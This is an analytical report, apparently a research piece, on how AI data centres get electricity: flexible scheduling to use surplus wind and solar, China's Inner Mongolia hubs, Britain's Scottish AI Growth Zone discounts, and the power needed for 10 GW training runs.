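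An AI company could afford the solar design, because paying $109 per MWh instead of $50 raises the total cost of computing by about 8%. For a 1 GW site over five years, the extra cost is $2.6 billion, about as much as the equipment loses in five months idle. The design makes sense for a company that expects to wait more than five months for a grid connection and can get the land, panels and batteries sooner. For a Bitcoin miner with total costs of $84 per MWh, the same increase in the price of power would raise total costs by about 70%.

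Gas is the simplest way to fill the gaps, but surplus wind then saves little besides fuel. Texas gas averaged $3.06 per million Btu in 2025, so free wind power saves about $31 for each MWh it replaces from a simple gas turbine. If wind covered a fifth of the site's needs, the saving would average $6 per MWh across all the site's electricity, less than 1% of the cost of computing. The developer would still have to build the whole gas plant for the hours without wind.

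Developers in West Texas have mostly kept or sought a grid connection. McEntush writes that every data centre he knows of with on-site power is meant to connect to the grid as soon as it can, mainly because on-site power almost always costs more than grid power. In July 2026 Crusoe and the energy company Lancium announced another 1 GW campus at Childress, in the south-eastern corner of the Panhandle (Crusoe, 2026). It will have solar power but will also draw on the grid.

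## Shifting computation to hours and regions with surplus power

A data centre can use surplus wind and solar power without being next to the farm that produces it, if its owner can choose when and where the computing happens. The owner can delay work until the grid has power to spare, or send it to a data centre in a region with a surplus.

### What delaying or moving work requires

Both moves need jobs that can wait or travel, which mostly means training and batch work. They also need spare machines, because chips that are catching up on delayed work can't do anything else. Knittel, Senga and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Data Centers and the Grid*, a working paper from MIT, express the limit as

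work caught up in an hour ≤ capacity − scheduled load + work put off in that hour

A 1 GW site with a scheduled load of 800 MW has 200 MW of spare capacity for delayed work. If it puts off 200 MW of work for six hours, it needs another six hours to catch up. With a scheduled load of 950 MW, it would need 24 hours. A site already scheduled at full capacity can run delayed work only by putting off other jobs.

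Companies have little reason to buy extra servers just to shift work. At $685 of equipment cost per MWh, an extra megawatt of servers used 12 hours a day to catch up on delayed work would add $1,370 to the cost of each MWh it processed. Moving that MWh to a cheaper hour usually saves tens of dollars. *Carbon Explorer* (2022) moves flexible work from the hours with the most carbon-intensive power to those with the least until the work or the servers run out, so shifting more work may require more servers.

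Shifting computation therefore relies mostly on machines that would be idle anyway. Training draws steady power, while demand for inference follows business and social hours, as Huang, Deb and Zareipour (2026) describe in *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*. Chips that serve chatbots are probably least busy at night, when wind power is often available but solar power is not.

A job sent to another region also needs its data there. Saving the state of a training run as a checkpoint can take only seconds (Wan, Fang and Li, 2025, *Grid Operational Benefit Analysis of Data Center Spatial Flexibility*), but copying it elsewhere takes longer. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, a 10-terabyte checkpoint would take about 13 minutes and a petabyte of training data about 22 hours. To move training at short notice, an operator has to keep the data at both sites and have a free block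 of chips at the second. Moving a run doesn't require the constant fast link that splitting it between sites would.

### Google's carbon-aware scheduler

In 2020, Google began delaying computing work to hours when the grid's electricity produced lower emissions. *Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the system. Once a day, software forecast how much computing each cluster would need and how much carbon dioxide the local grid would emit per unit of electricity in each hour. It then set hourly caps on each cluster's computing for the next day, with lower caps in the hours with the highest emissions.

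When a cluster reached its cap, jobs that could wait, such as video processing, simulation and machine learning, stayed in a queue. Search, Maps, YouTube and cloud customers' work ran as usual. The delayed jobs had to finish within 24 hours, and Google aimed to miss that target no more than about one day a month. To leave a margin for error, it set the caps to total more than the expected work.

The margin limited how much work a cluster could shift. In one cluster, the margin was 18%. The caps halved flexible work there during the highest-emission hours, which lowered power use by 8% for six hours. In a second cluster, demand was harder to forecast, so the margin was 33% and a similar drop lasted only three hours. A third cluster had so little flexible work that its power use hardly changed. On any given day, about 10% of clusters were too full to take part or had too little data.

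Radovanović and colleagues chose those three clusters as illustrations. They also ran an experiment at one campus for two months from February 2021, in which each cluster had a 50% chance each day of running under the caps. Average power in the highest-emission hours was 1–2% lower with the caps, which would be 10–20 MW at a 1 GW site. The effect was small partly because Google normally keeps all its working machines switched on, and idle machines still draw power.

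Longer and deeper caps slightly reduced the total flexible work the clusters did, perhaps partly because some jobs moved to other clusters. The researchers did not estimate how much carbon the system saved. They warned that multiplying the change in power use by the grid's carbon intensity could give the wrong answer.

Google now shifts computation mainly to help the grid during peak demand. It cut its demand during three grid emergencies in Omaha in 2024, according to Latitude Media's *Google expands demand response to target machine learning workloads*. Canary Media's *Google’s new plan to keep its data centers from stressing the grid* cites a Department of Energy report that found no other American example of data centres adjusting their demand to the needs of the grid.

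E&E News' *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* reports that Google also uses the platform for the 1 GW of load reduction in its utility contracts and to get ahead in the connection queue. An earlier connection is worth far more to Google than running jobs in cleaner hours.

### Why costs fall but emissions can rise

*Flexible data centers reduce power system costs but can increase emissions* (Senga, Wang and Knittel, 2026), the published version of the MIT paper, simulates how flexible data centres affect the grid, whereas Google's experiment measured what happened inside its data centres. The model finds the cheapest combination of building, closing and running power plants for a single year, with data-centre demand at the level forecast for 2030. It covers Texas, the mid-Atlantic and the western states, which account for 82% of projected US data-centre demand.

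They assumed that data centres normally run at about 80% of capacity, so at most 20% of their load can shift. They varied how much of this 20% was flexible, and let work move up to 24 hours earlier or later. The table compares full flexibility with none.

| | Texas | Mid-Atlantic | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar share of generation | 54% | 22% | 33% |
| Change in total power system cost | −5.3% | −4.6% | −2.8% |
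| Change in emissions | −38.5% | +4.2% | −1.8% |
| Change in emissions if coal plants cannot close | −3.3% | +4.5% | +0.2% |
| Change in emissions with a carbon price of $10 a tonne | −16.3% | −4.1% | −5.1% |

Costs fell in every case tested, because moving work out of peak hours reduces the need for plants that run only at the peak. The effect on emissions depends on which plants supply power in the hours the work moves to. In Texas, flexible demand makes wind farms more profitable, so in the model more of them are built and coal plants close. In the mid-Atlantic, there is too little wind and solar power to run all the shifted work, and coal supplies much of the rest.

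Coal plants are slow and costly to turn up and down. Without flexible data centres, mid-Atlantic coal plants run at high output in the evening and cut back when solar power is plentiful. Flexible data centres make demand steadier. Some coal plants close, but the rest run at an average of 59% of capacity instead of 50%, and spend 4,526 hours a year at 68–78% of capacity, up from 898.

Senga and colleagues tested this explanation by assuming that wind and solar farms in Texas cost 30% more to build and maintain. Wind and solar power fell to 21% of generation, coal plants stayed open, and flexible data centres raised emissions by up to 5%. In the mid-Atlantic, however, flexibility raised emissions by 4.2% even when the researchers increased wind and solar construction to 150% of the lowest-cost amount.

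The model includes no cost for shifting work, assumes perfect knowledge of the year's weather and demand, and puts no limit on how much new generation companies can build by 2030. The last assumption matters most in Texas, where the large fall in emissions depends on new wind farms replacing coal. If wind construction is slow, or if owners or regulators keep coal plants open to meet data-centre demand, the fall could be much closer to 3%.

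### When shifting is worth more than cutting

A grid can also benefit when data centres sometimes use less power and never make up the work. *Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) compares this curtailment with shifting work in simulations of PJM and South Korea. The PJM model has 21 zones, and the Korean model uses a synthetic network of 193 connection points. In the main case, 30% of data-centre load is firm, 50% can move to another hour of the same day or to another zone, and 20% can be cut by up to 5% of its yearly energy.

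In PJM this mix lowers total costs by 6% in 2028 and 19% in 2038, mostly by moving work between zones. In 2038, with an assumed 74.8 GW of data centres, 11.8 TWh of work moves between zones, most of it from Dominion's territory in Virginia to the Chicago area. Emerald AI moved inference along the same route in its trial. Shortening the time allowed for catching up on delayed work from 24 hours to four raises PJM's costs by less than 0.02%, because the work can move to another zone instead.

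The 19% saving probably overstates what moving work would achieve. About $12.7 billion of the $18.7 billion saved each year comes from lower penalties for missing renewable-power and generating-capacity targets. In the model, the renewable targets apply only to firm load, and a flexible data centre receives a fixed capacity credit worth half its flexible load. Both rules lower the penalties even if no work moves. Khanal and colleagues call their estimate of the capacity benefit an upper bound.

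In Korea the benefit comes from delaying work and is much smaller, at 0.3% in 2028 and 1.2% in 2038. Flexible demand makes it worth building 8.2 GW of new solar power by 2028 instead of 7.7 GW. By 2038 a strict national carbon cap has already pushed solar construction to its limit of 40.9 GW. Data centres then delay work until midday, when solar power is plentiful, so Korea needs 1.2 GW less gas capacity and 0.3 GW less battery storage.

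Cutting load looks even cheaper than shifting it. In PJM, when half the data-centre load is firm and the other half is split between load that can be shifted and load that can be cut, the cheapest split in 2038 has no shiftable load at any tested limit on cutting. In Korea, the choice makes almost no difference to cost when only 5% of the load's energy can be cut, but cutting becomes cheaper as that limit rises.

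This ranking depends on the model charging $10 for each MWh of delayed work and $2 for each MWh sent elsewhere, but nothing for work that stops. In the main case for PJM in 2028, data centres stop 1.4 TWh of work. At $685 per MWh, that would waste nearly $1 billion of equipment time, equal to almost half of that year's $2.2 billion saving. An operator with idle machines would therefore usually prefer to delay or move the work. But the model's shifting needs many spare machines, since catching up can raise a site's load to 50% above normal.

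### How much curtailed power shifting recovers

Two simulations from the University of Houston estimate how much curtailed solar power data centres could recover by shifting work. Both use standard test networks that don't represent real grids. Wan and colleagues used one with 73 connection points, and Wan and Li (2026), in *Data Center Spatio-Temporal Load Flexibility in Security-Constrained Unit Commitment*, used one with 24.

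| | Wan and colleagues | Wan and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Period simulated | Three separate moments | One clear day |
| Data centres | Three, drawing 1,450 MW | Two, drawing 1,134 MW on average |
| Maximum they could draw | 2,700 MW | 1,700 MW |
| Solar farms | 2,800 MW | 3,380 MW |
| Share of load that can shift | 50% | 30% |
| Curtailment avoided by moving work | 41–61% | 66% |
| Curtailment avoided by delaying work | Not tested | 50% |
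| Curtailment avoided by both | Not tested | 84% |

Both groups placed solar farms where the lines could not carry all their output, and Wan and Li sized theirs so that some output would be wasted. The percentages therefore show what shifting can do in a favourable case. The data centres also have ample spare capacity, using only 54% of their maximum power in the first simulation and 67% in the second.

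In the second simulation, delaying and moving work together recovered about 1,500 MWh of solar output in a day, worth roughly $75,000 at $50 per MWh. The unused computing capacity would cost over $9 million a day, so no company would buy it for that purpose. But much of it is idle only because demand for computing varies during the day, so using it for solar power costs little.

Moving work recovered more solar power, but delaying it did more to relieve overloaded lines and cut costs. Wan and Li caution that this ranking depends on the network and where its solar farms are. *A Cherry-Picking Approach to Large Load Shaping for More Effective Carbon Reduction* (2026) also favours moving work as a way to cut emissions. In its simulation of two 400 MW data centres that can each vary their demand between 320 and 480 MW, sending work from a zone that relies on fossil fuels to one with curtailed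 renewables lowers costs, curtailment and emissions.

A developer can get part of this benefit without spare machines by choosing a better site at the start. The Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026) summarises a study of 1 GW and 2 GW data centres on a simulated grid the size of Texas's. When the data centres agreed to cut or shift their load while the grid was under stress, 9–21% more sites could host them. The researchers estimate that choosing such sites in advance could shorten the wait for a connection from 5–8 years to 12–18 months.

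### Surplus wind or more coal and gas

Shifting a megawatt-hour (MWh) of computing work to another hour or region lowers output at one power plant and raises it at another. The shift absorbs surplus power only if the second plant is a wind or solar farm that the grid operator would otherwise have curtailed. An efficient gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh and a coal plant roughly one tonne, so moving a MWh from gas to surplus wind saves about 0.4 tonnes, while moving it from gas to coal adds about 0.6 tonnes. If work shifted away from gas ran on coal whenever there was no surplus, more than 60% of it would have to run on surplus power for emissions to fall.

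Few grids have enough surplus power to support this kind of shifting all year. In Texas, most of the surplus can't reach other areas because the power lines are full, so work there would have to move to the windy side of the lines as well as to another hour. Delaying jobs works well for solar surpluses, which usually last a few hours around noon, but a job that must finish within 24 hours can't wait out a windless week. Huang and colleagues note that demand is growing fastest in Virginia and Texas, where gas plants usually supply any additional power. Shifting work between hours when gas supplies the additional power changes emissions very little.

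Over several years, changing which plants get built or closed can matter more than changing hourly output. Flexible data centres cut emissions in the MIT model of Texas because they help new wind farms replace coal. In the 2038 simulation of PJM, they remove the need for almost 9 GW of new nuclear plants, while new gas and solar capacity stays the same. Older coal and gas plants would probably have to run more to replace the lost nuclear output, although Khanal and colleagues do not report emissions for PJM.

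New data centres add to total demand, however flexible they are. Senga and colleagues estimate that data-centre growth to 2030 would raise annual emissions by 47 million tonnes in the mid-Atlantic, 55 million in Texas and 46 million in the West. Making the data centres fully flexible would cancel the whole increase in Texas and about 4 million tonnes in the West, but add another 12 million in the mid-Atlantic.

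A carbon price of $10 a tonne changes the mid-Atlantic result. It adds about $10 to the cost of a MWh from coal but only $4 to a MWh from gas, so work that moves off-peak is less likely to run on coal. In the model, the price alone cuts the region's emissions by a third, and flexible data centres then cut them by another 4%.

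## Inner Mongolia and Scotland: governments that steer computing towards surplus wind

Shifting computing work from hour to hour requires spare machines, but a company chooses a data centre's location only once. Two governments are trying to steer that choice towards places with surplus wind. China plans where its large data centres go and what power they use, while Britain has offered cheaper electricity to data centres near Scottish wind farms.

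### "Eastern Data, Western Computing"

Most of China's largest cities are in the east, and its best wind and sunshine are in the north and west. In early 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme with eight national hubs containing ten data-centre clusters. Heavy computing goes to regions with cheap land and power, and fibre links them to the cities. By the end of 2025 the hubs held more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity, according to OKDIARIO's *Bajo tierra, en cuevas, y entrenando también inteligencia artificial para robots*. That figure overstates the move west, because some hubs are in the east, around Shanghai and in Guangdong.

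The programme has since become part of energy policy. In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, Ma (2026) writes that the national energy plan for 2026–30, published in June 2026, treats computing as a load to plan together with clean power. Ma concludes that the government wants data centres to absorb surplus wind and solar output. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, and Qinghai and Xinjiang may be next. All four regions have some of China's highest curtailment rates. Caixin (2026) attributes curtailment to wind and solar capacity that has grown faster than the grid can absorb it.

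In regions this windy, even a low curtailment rate wastes a lot of power. Inner Mongolia had 117 GW of wind farms in June, almost four times the British total, according to Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. If they average 35% of their maximum output, each percentage point of curtailment wastes 3.6 TWh a year, or about 410 MW around the clock. But developers have committed to about 15 GW of computing around the city of Ulanqab alone, which would need more than a third of the region's wind output, so surplus wind could supply only a small part of it. Inner Mongolia also has about 130 GW of fossil-fuel plants, mostly coal, which can run when the wind drops.

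The government wants new data centres in the hubs to get at least 80% of their electricity from green sources. In Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, the share is already above 86%, OKDIARIO reports. A data centre can reach such a share through its purchases over a year, even if the wind wasn't always blowing when it used the power.

Large Chinese users normally buy electricity in the market, directly or through a retailer (Gao, Wang and Li, 2026, in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*). Since a notice in May 2025, a wind or solar farm has also been able to supply one user over a dedicated line. A second notice, in May 2026, allowed a farm to supply several users, such as the companies in an industrial park. These users must consume at least 60% of the farm's yearly output (SMM, *Two Departments*, 2026). This rule keeps developers from building large farms that rely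 on the public grid to take most of the power.

By April 2026 officials had approved 99 direct-line projects with 34 GW of wind and solar capacity, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai accelerates development of green power direct connection* (2026). These projects serve all kinds of industry and may not all be running yet. One of them, a 500 MW solar farm at Zhongwei in Ningxia, began supplying a cluster of data centres directly in February, The Next Web (2026) reports. If the farm averages 20% of its maximum output, which is reasonable for solar panels, it would provide about 100 MW.

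A larger project in Ulanqab shows that "green" power is not always surplus power. According to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*, the Chinese wind-turbine maker Envision is building an 800 MW campus and expects its own wind farms, with 420 MW of turbines, to meet over 60% of the needs of the first two phases. Those phases will draw 240 MW. If the turbines averaged 40% of their maximum output, they would produce 168 MW, or 70% of that demand, and four-hour batteries would cover short lulls. Because Envision is adding wind farms to match the new demand, the campus may do little for existing farms whose output the grid already curtails.

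### Huawei's site at Horinger

Horinger, a district near Hohhot long known for its dairy industry, now has 62 data-centre projects at various stages, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones, network equipment and AI chips, began clearing land for its campus there in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks the construction in satellite images. The table gives computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many operations per second.

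| Date | Buildings running | Power for computing equipment | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| Early 2028 (forecast) | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

Epoch AI measured the cooling towers to estimate how much heat each building can shed, and from that how much power its servers can use. The first four buildings could cool 286 MW of equipment, close to the 304 MW capacity of the site's substation. Epoch AI then used Huawei's sales to estimate that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, introduced in 2025, and 8,000 of the older 910B, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

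Epoch AI assumes that servers fill only about 76% of the racks, the rate reported for the whole district, so it expects the four buildings to draw 216 MW instead of 286 MW. If the assumption holds for Huawei's campus, a quarter of its space has power and cooling but no chips.

Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Memphis that is currently the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It has about 17% of the power of Colossus 2, whose computers needed nearly 1 GW by July. The rest of the gap comes from Horinger's chips, which do only about 40% as much computing per megawatt. This matches a SemiAnalysis estimate, cited by Xataka, that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as China's. Epoch AI (2026) finds that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Even if Horinger were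 1.4 times as large as estimated, it would have only a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips affordable. Data centres in Horinger pay about $50 per MWh, so using 2.5 MWh for work that Nvidia's chips could do with one adds $75. The equipment costs far more. Spread over the electricity its computers can use in five years, the value of the $6.4 billion site comes to about $860 per MWh. But cheap electricity cannot make up for chips that Huawei cannot produce. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, and Chinese factories cannot yet meet domestic demand. Világgazdaság reports that data centres using Chinese chips can get lower taxes and cheaper power and water. These incentives raise demand for the chips without adding to the supply.

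Other sites in the region depend on the same supply. The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, but the schedule depends on Huawei's production, according to TechNode (2026). DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and does not currently plan to train models on them. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), a campus in Ulanqab run by the data-centre company VNET is already larger than Horinger, with 221 MW and 123,000 H100 equivalents, and its chips may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

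China therefore has the opposite problem to developers in Virginia, who can buy chips but must wait for power. Abundant power has let China build data centres quickly, typically in 12–18 months against 18–24 in the United States. By October China had about 24 GW of data centres running and another 50 GW under construction or announced, while the United States had 56 GW running. How much computing China's data centres provide will depend on how many chips Huawei and its rivals can make.

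### Distance and idle machines

Distance adds little delay for users of the western sites, though critics worry that the sites are too far away. Horinger is about 400 km from Beijing, which uses over 80% of Horinger's computing capacity. A signal takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between them and back by fibre. A site 3,000 km away would add about 30 milliseconds, roughly the delay that Emerald AI measured when it sent chatbot requests from Virginia to Chicago. Distance is a bigger obstacle for work that needs constant exchanges with other systems in the cities, and for moving large datasets.

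Idle machines are a more serious objection. The Chinese internet company Tencent estimated that computing centres in China used less than 30% of their GPU capacity on average, ABC Color reports. At Horinger's equipment cost, a MWh of computing would cost about $1,200 at the 71% utilisation assumed in American cost models, but almost $2,900 at 30%. Choosing Horinger over Beijing, where industrial power costs about $112 per MWh, saves only $62 per MWh.

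Tencent's estimate probably includes many small or outdated centres, and demand has since grown. Világgazdaság reports that rental prices for chips are rising as people use more AI agents, and that oversupply does not look like a serious danger. One company in Horinger told reporters that it installs only the capacity its customers have ordered, plus 10% for peaks. China could still have idle machines in one place and a shortage of advanced chips in another, because old chips can't do all the work of new ones.

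### Why Britain pays Scottish wind farms to switch off

Unlike Texas, Britain has one wholesale electricity price for the whole country, so a Scottish wind farm can sell its output at the national price even when the lines to England are full. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances the British grid, then has to adjust generation to match what the lines can carry.

In a simplified example from Harper (2026), *UK Wind Curtailment Costs Pass £1 Billion in 2026*, Scottish wind farms produce 12 units of electricity, Scotland uses three, and the lines south can safely carry six. NESO pays wind farms to produce three units less and pays plants in England, often gas-fired, to produce three more. Customers pay for both through their bills. The cheapest farms to turn down tend to be the newest and largest, according to UKERC's *Transmission Network Unavailability*, so some of Scotland's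 best wind farms lose the most output.

The power lines between Scotland and England can carry about 6.7 GW. Maintenance and upgrades often reduce that, so much of the work that will relieve the congestion worsens it in the meantime. By 2030 Scotland could have 38 GW of generation and about 6 GW of demand.

Published costs differ because they cover different things. Harper calculates from NESO data that keeping flows within the limits of the lines cost £1.383 billion between 1 January and 8 August 2026, up 37% on the year before. That figure includes the cost of using plants other than wind farms and of managing bottlenecks elsewhere in Britain. The Wasted Wind tracker, run by the energy supplier Octopus, counts only the cost of turning down wind farms and replacing their power. Its estimate for 2025 was £1.46 billion, made up of about £380 million paid to wind farms and £1.08 billion for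 replacement generation. The 2026 total passed £1 billion in August, two months earlier than in 2025, according to smartestEnergy (2026).

NESO turned down about 6.7 TWh of wind power by 8 August 2026, a fifth more than in the same period of 2025, at a cost of roughly £150 per MWh. The cost depends as much on the price of replacement power as on the weather. In June 2026 NESO turned down 442 GWh less wind than in June 2025, but the cost of managing full lines fell by only £9.5 million, to £181.3 million. According to Harper, the government projects a cost of about £7 billion in 2030, before new lines bring it down.

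### The discount for AI Growth Zones

Britain's government is offering data centres an electricity discount to attract them to places with surplus wind. The discount applies in AI Growth Zones, areas where the government also promises faster planning decisions and grid connections. *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out discounts from April 2027 of up to £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in north-east England. A 500 MW data centre could save up to £80 million a year. The government plans to exempt the data centres from part of the system charges that other customers pay and to review the scheme in 2030.

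These terms have not yet taken effect. They depend on legislation and a consultation, and on 6 December 2026 the Scottish Greens' *Labour government must rethink "shameful" discounts for data centres bills* still described the discount as a proposal. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), a separate set of government expectations published in October, asks data centres to cover any energy costs they create. The government will therefore have to show that data centres receiving the discount still cover those costs.

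Scotland's only AI growth zone so far is in Lanarkshire, near Glasgow. The government named it in January 2026, with £8.2 billion of private investment promised by the data-centre company DataVita and the AI cloud company CoreWeave. In August DataVita secured £300 million, backed by a £202 million state guarantee, to expand its existing data centre, DV1, and build a second, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Scotland gets AI growth zone boost in Lanarkshire* reports that DataVita also plans more than 500 MW of on-site power within four years. In an investigation, the Guardian accused the developers of misrepresenting their power supply plans, according to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026).

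The developer Apatura has applied for zone status for a 550 MW data centre at Ravenscraig, a former steelworks also in Lanarkshire. Nearly 30 Scottish projects are seeking 9.7 GW of grid capacity, according to Modern Scot's *Scottish Data Centres Are Seeking 9.7GW of Grid Capacity* (2026). That is more than twice Scotland's peak winter demand of about 4 GW. Many of these projects will never be built. Across Britain, data centres account for about 73 GW of the queue, and the regulator, Ofgem, considers a significant share of them speculative or unviable. The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) reports that Ofgem has proposed a refundable fee of £237,500–712,500 per MW, which developers would forfeit if they dropped out. Even the lower figure is several times the deposit in Texas, where a developer who drops out loses a fifth of it.

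### Direction and price compared

| | Inner Mongolia | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Siting plan, green-power rules, direct lines | Discount of up to £24 per MWh |
| Price of power | About $50 per MWh | At least £205 per MWh before the discount |
| Computing running | 170 MW at Horinger, 221 MW at VNET's site | Existing centres such as DV1 |
| Planned | About 15 GW around Ulanqab | 9.7 GW in the queue |
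| Main limit | Supply of advanced chips | Grid connections and finance |

China's approach has produced far more computing. Inner Mongolia's capacity almost quadrupled in the two years to August 2026. Cheap land, cold weather and low power prices contributed along with the siting plan, so developers might have built much of this without instructions from Beijing. Neither country has published figures on how much of the power its data centres use would otherwise have been curtailed.

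Britain's discount is too small to change many decisions alone. The Scottish Greens put the yearly electricity bill of a 500 MW data centre at around £900 million, which gives the table's £205 per MWh if the site runs all year. The discount would take about 9% off that bill, but £24 is only about 3% of the cost of the computing done with each MWh. A faster connection is worth much more. In October Microsoft pulled out of a £2 billion data centre in Essex, reportedly because enough power might not arrive until the early to mid-2030s. DSIT says its whole package for the zones could bring power up to five years sooner.

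The discount also applies to every MWh a data centre uses, including on still days. If replacing a curtailed MWh costs £150, the scheme pays for itself only when at least 16% of a site's power would otherwise be wasted. A single 500 MW site could well reach that share, because NESO turned down an average of about 1.3 GW of wind through early August. Each further site would have less surplus to use, and 9.7 GW of steady demand would need power from other plants for most of the year.

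Location within Scotland matters too, because two more bottlenecks inside the country can each carry only about 4 GW. Lanarkshire lies south of both, so a data centre there can use wind power from southern Scotland that would not fit on the lines to England, but it can't help a wind farm in the far north when the lines in between are full. A discount that varied with these bottlenecks would better guide where data centres are built. Octopus Energy would go further and let wholesale prices vary by region, which would cut the price for everyone near surplus wind. Octopus, which sells electricity to households, would gain from some of the changes it proposes.

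Opponents mostly worry about household bills. A Scottish government official warned in March that local people could "bear the brunt of increased electricity prices" or face shortages, according to LBC's *‘Significant impacts and risks’ from data centres, government official cautions*. The Scottish Greens calculate that running every proposed large data centre would have added £317 to a Scottish household's bill, though developers are unlikely to build them all.

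DSIT promises that other customers will pay nothing extra, because the discount only passes on savings from curtailing less wind. Those savings may shrink soon after the data centres open. Two undersea cables, each able to carry 2 GW from Scotland to England, should start running in 2029. NESO will then pay less to turn wind farms down, and if the discount stayed the same, other customers would have to fund more of it.

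## The power needed for a ten-gigawatt training run

Companies can spread inference over many sites, wherever there is spare power. The largest training runs are harder to place because all the chips work on one model and exchange results every few seconds. The size of a run is therefore limited by the power its developer can get at one site, or at several sites with very fast links between them. Forecasts of the power needed for the largest run in 2030 range from 4 to 16 GW, while the largest AI data centre in November 2026 had about 1 GW of computing equipment.

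### Forecasts for a single run

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint paper with Epoch AI, puts the largest training runs of mid-2025 at 100–150 MW each, including cooling. xAI held the record with Grok 3 and Grok 4, which it trained on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at Colossus 1 in Memphis. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, needed 22 MW. The paper forecasts runs of 1–2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030.

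The forecast combines three trends:

growth in power = growth in computing ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

The computing used to train the largest models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. EPRI and Epoch AI assume that each year hardware will do 33–52% more computing per unit of energy and training runs will get 10–20% longer. With values near the middle of those ranges, the power needed grows by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.6, a year. In the past it grew only 2.2-fold a year, because runs were getting 25–50% longer each year. Runs are expected to lengthen more slowly now because many already take more than 100 days, and developers don't want to wait much longer while methods are improving quickly.

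The upper end of the range therefore depends on developers buying more chips to keep their runs short. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers might accept slower growth in computing instead. The forecast also leaves out limits on the supply of power, so it is closer to the power developers would like than to the power they will get. Epoch AI's other extrapolations give 6 GW for a run in 2030 and 9 GW for the largest AI supercomputer, but they come from the same group and use similar data, so their agreement adds little support.

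The record for the power of one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 MW of computing equipment, ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW. If the record keeps doubling at that pace, it will reach 10 GW in the summer of 2029.

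Known plans point to slower growth. The largest site on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should have 2.26 GW in the second quarter of 2028, when the trend would give about 3.6 GW. The record would then have doubled in about 16 months. But Epoch AI lists only sites where construction has started, and companies have built some very large sites in under two years, so a project that breaks ground in early 2027 could still surpass Fairwater.

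Runs also have some room to grow inside existing sites. If the largest run grew 2.2 times from 150 MW in 2025, it would need about 330 MW in 2026, a third of what New Carlisle can supply. The 1–2 GW run that EPRI expects in 2028 would fit at Fairwater. The developer would have to give up experiments and inference there for a few months but would not need a new kind of site. Finding enough power for one run probably becomes difficult only after 2028.

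### How Epoch AI changed its view

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the computing used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. On that trend, the largest run in 2030 would use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's training did. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four possible limits would allow.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, compared with GPT-4 |
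|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1–5 GW) | 500–15,000 times |
| Power across several sites (2–45 GW) | 1,000–100,000 times |
| Chip production | 5,000–300,000 times |
| Training data | 3,000–10 million times |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 150,000–5 million times |

It concluded that developers would probably run into the power limit first and chip production next, although the trend could continue to 2030.

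Epoch AI's estimate of the power supply was too low. It assumed that American data-centre capacity would grow about 15% a year, roughly what utilities were forecasting. That left 30 GW for AI in 2030, of which one company might use 26%, or 8 GW, for a single training run. AI data centres worldwide had already reached about 30 GW by the end of 2025, and if the recent trend continues, those in the United States alone would reach 100 GW by 2030.

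By December 2025, researchers at Epoch AI were arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Ostrovsky wrote in July 2026 that American power supply will "probably" keep up with demand from data centres. His reasons are that electricity is cheap compared with chips, developers can install gas turbines quickly, data centres could free up grid capacity by cutting their load at peak times, and companies can link several sites for one training run.

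The arguments about cost and gas have held up well. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power, but by summer 2026 the turbines at Southaven could produce 1.8 GW. There is less evidence for load reduction, since the published trials on AI clusters reached only about 130 kW. Ostrovsky admits that if reducing load were easy, data centres would already be doing it.

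### Training one model at 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) describes how a developer could train one model with 10 GW of power spread over the eastern United States. The design puts a data centre beside each of 23 gas plants between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia that have 300–800 MW of spare capacity each. A 4,800 km ring of fibre connects the data centres.

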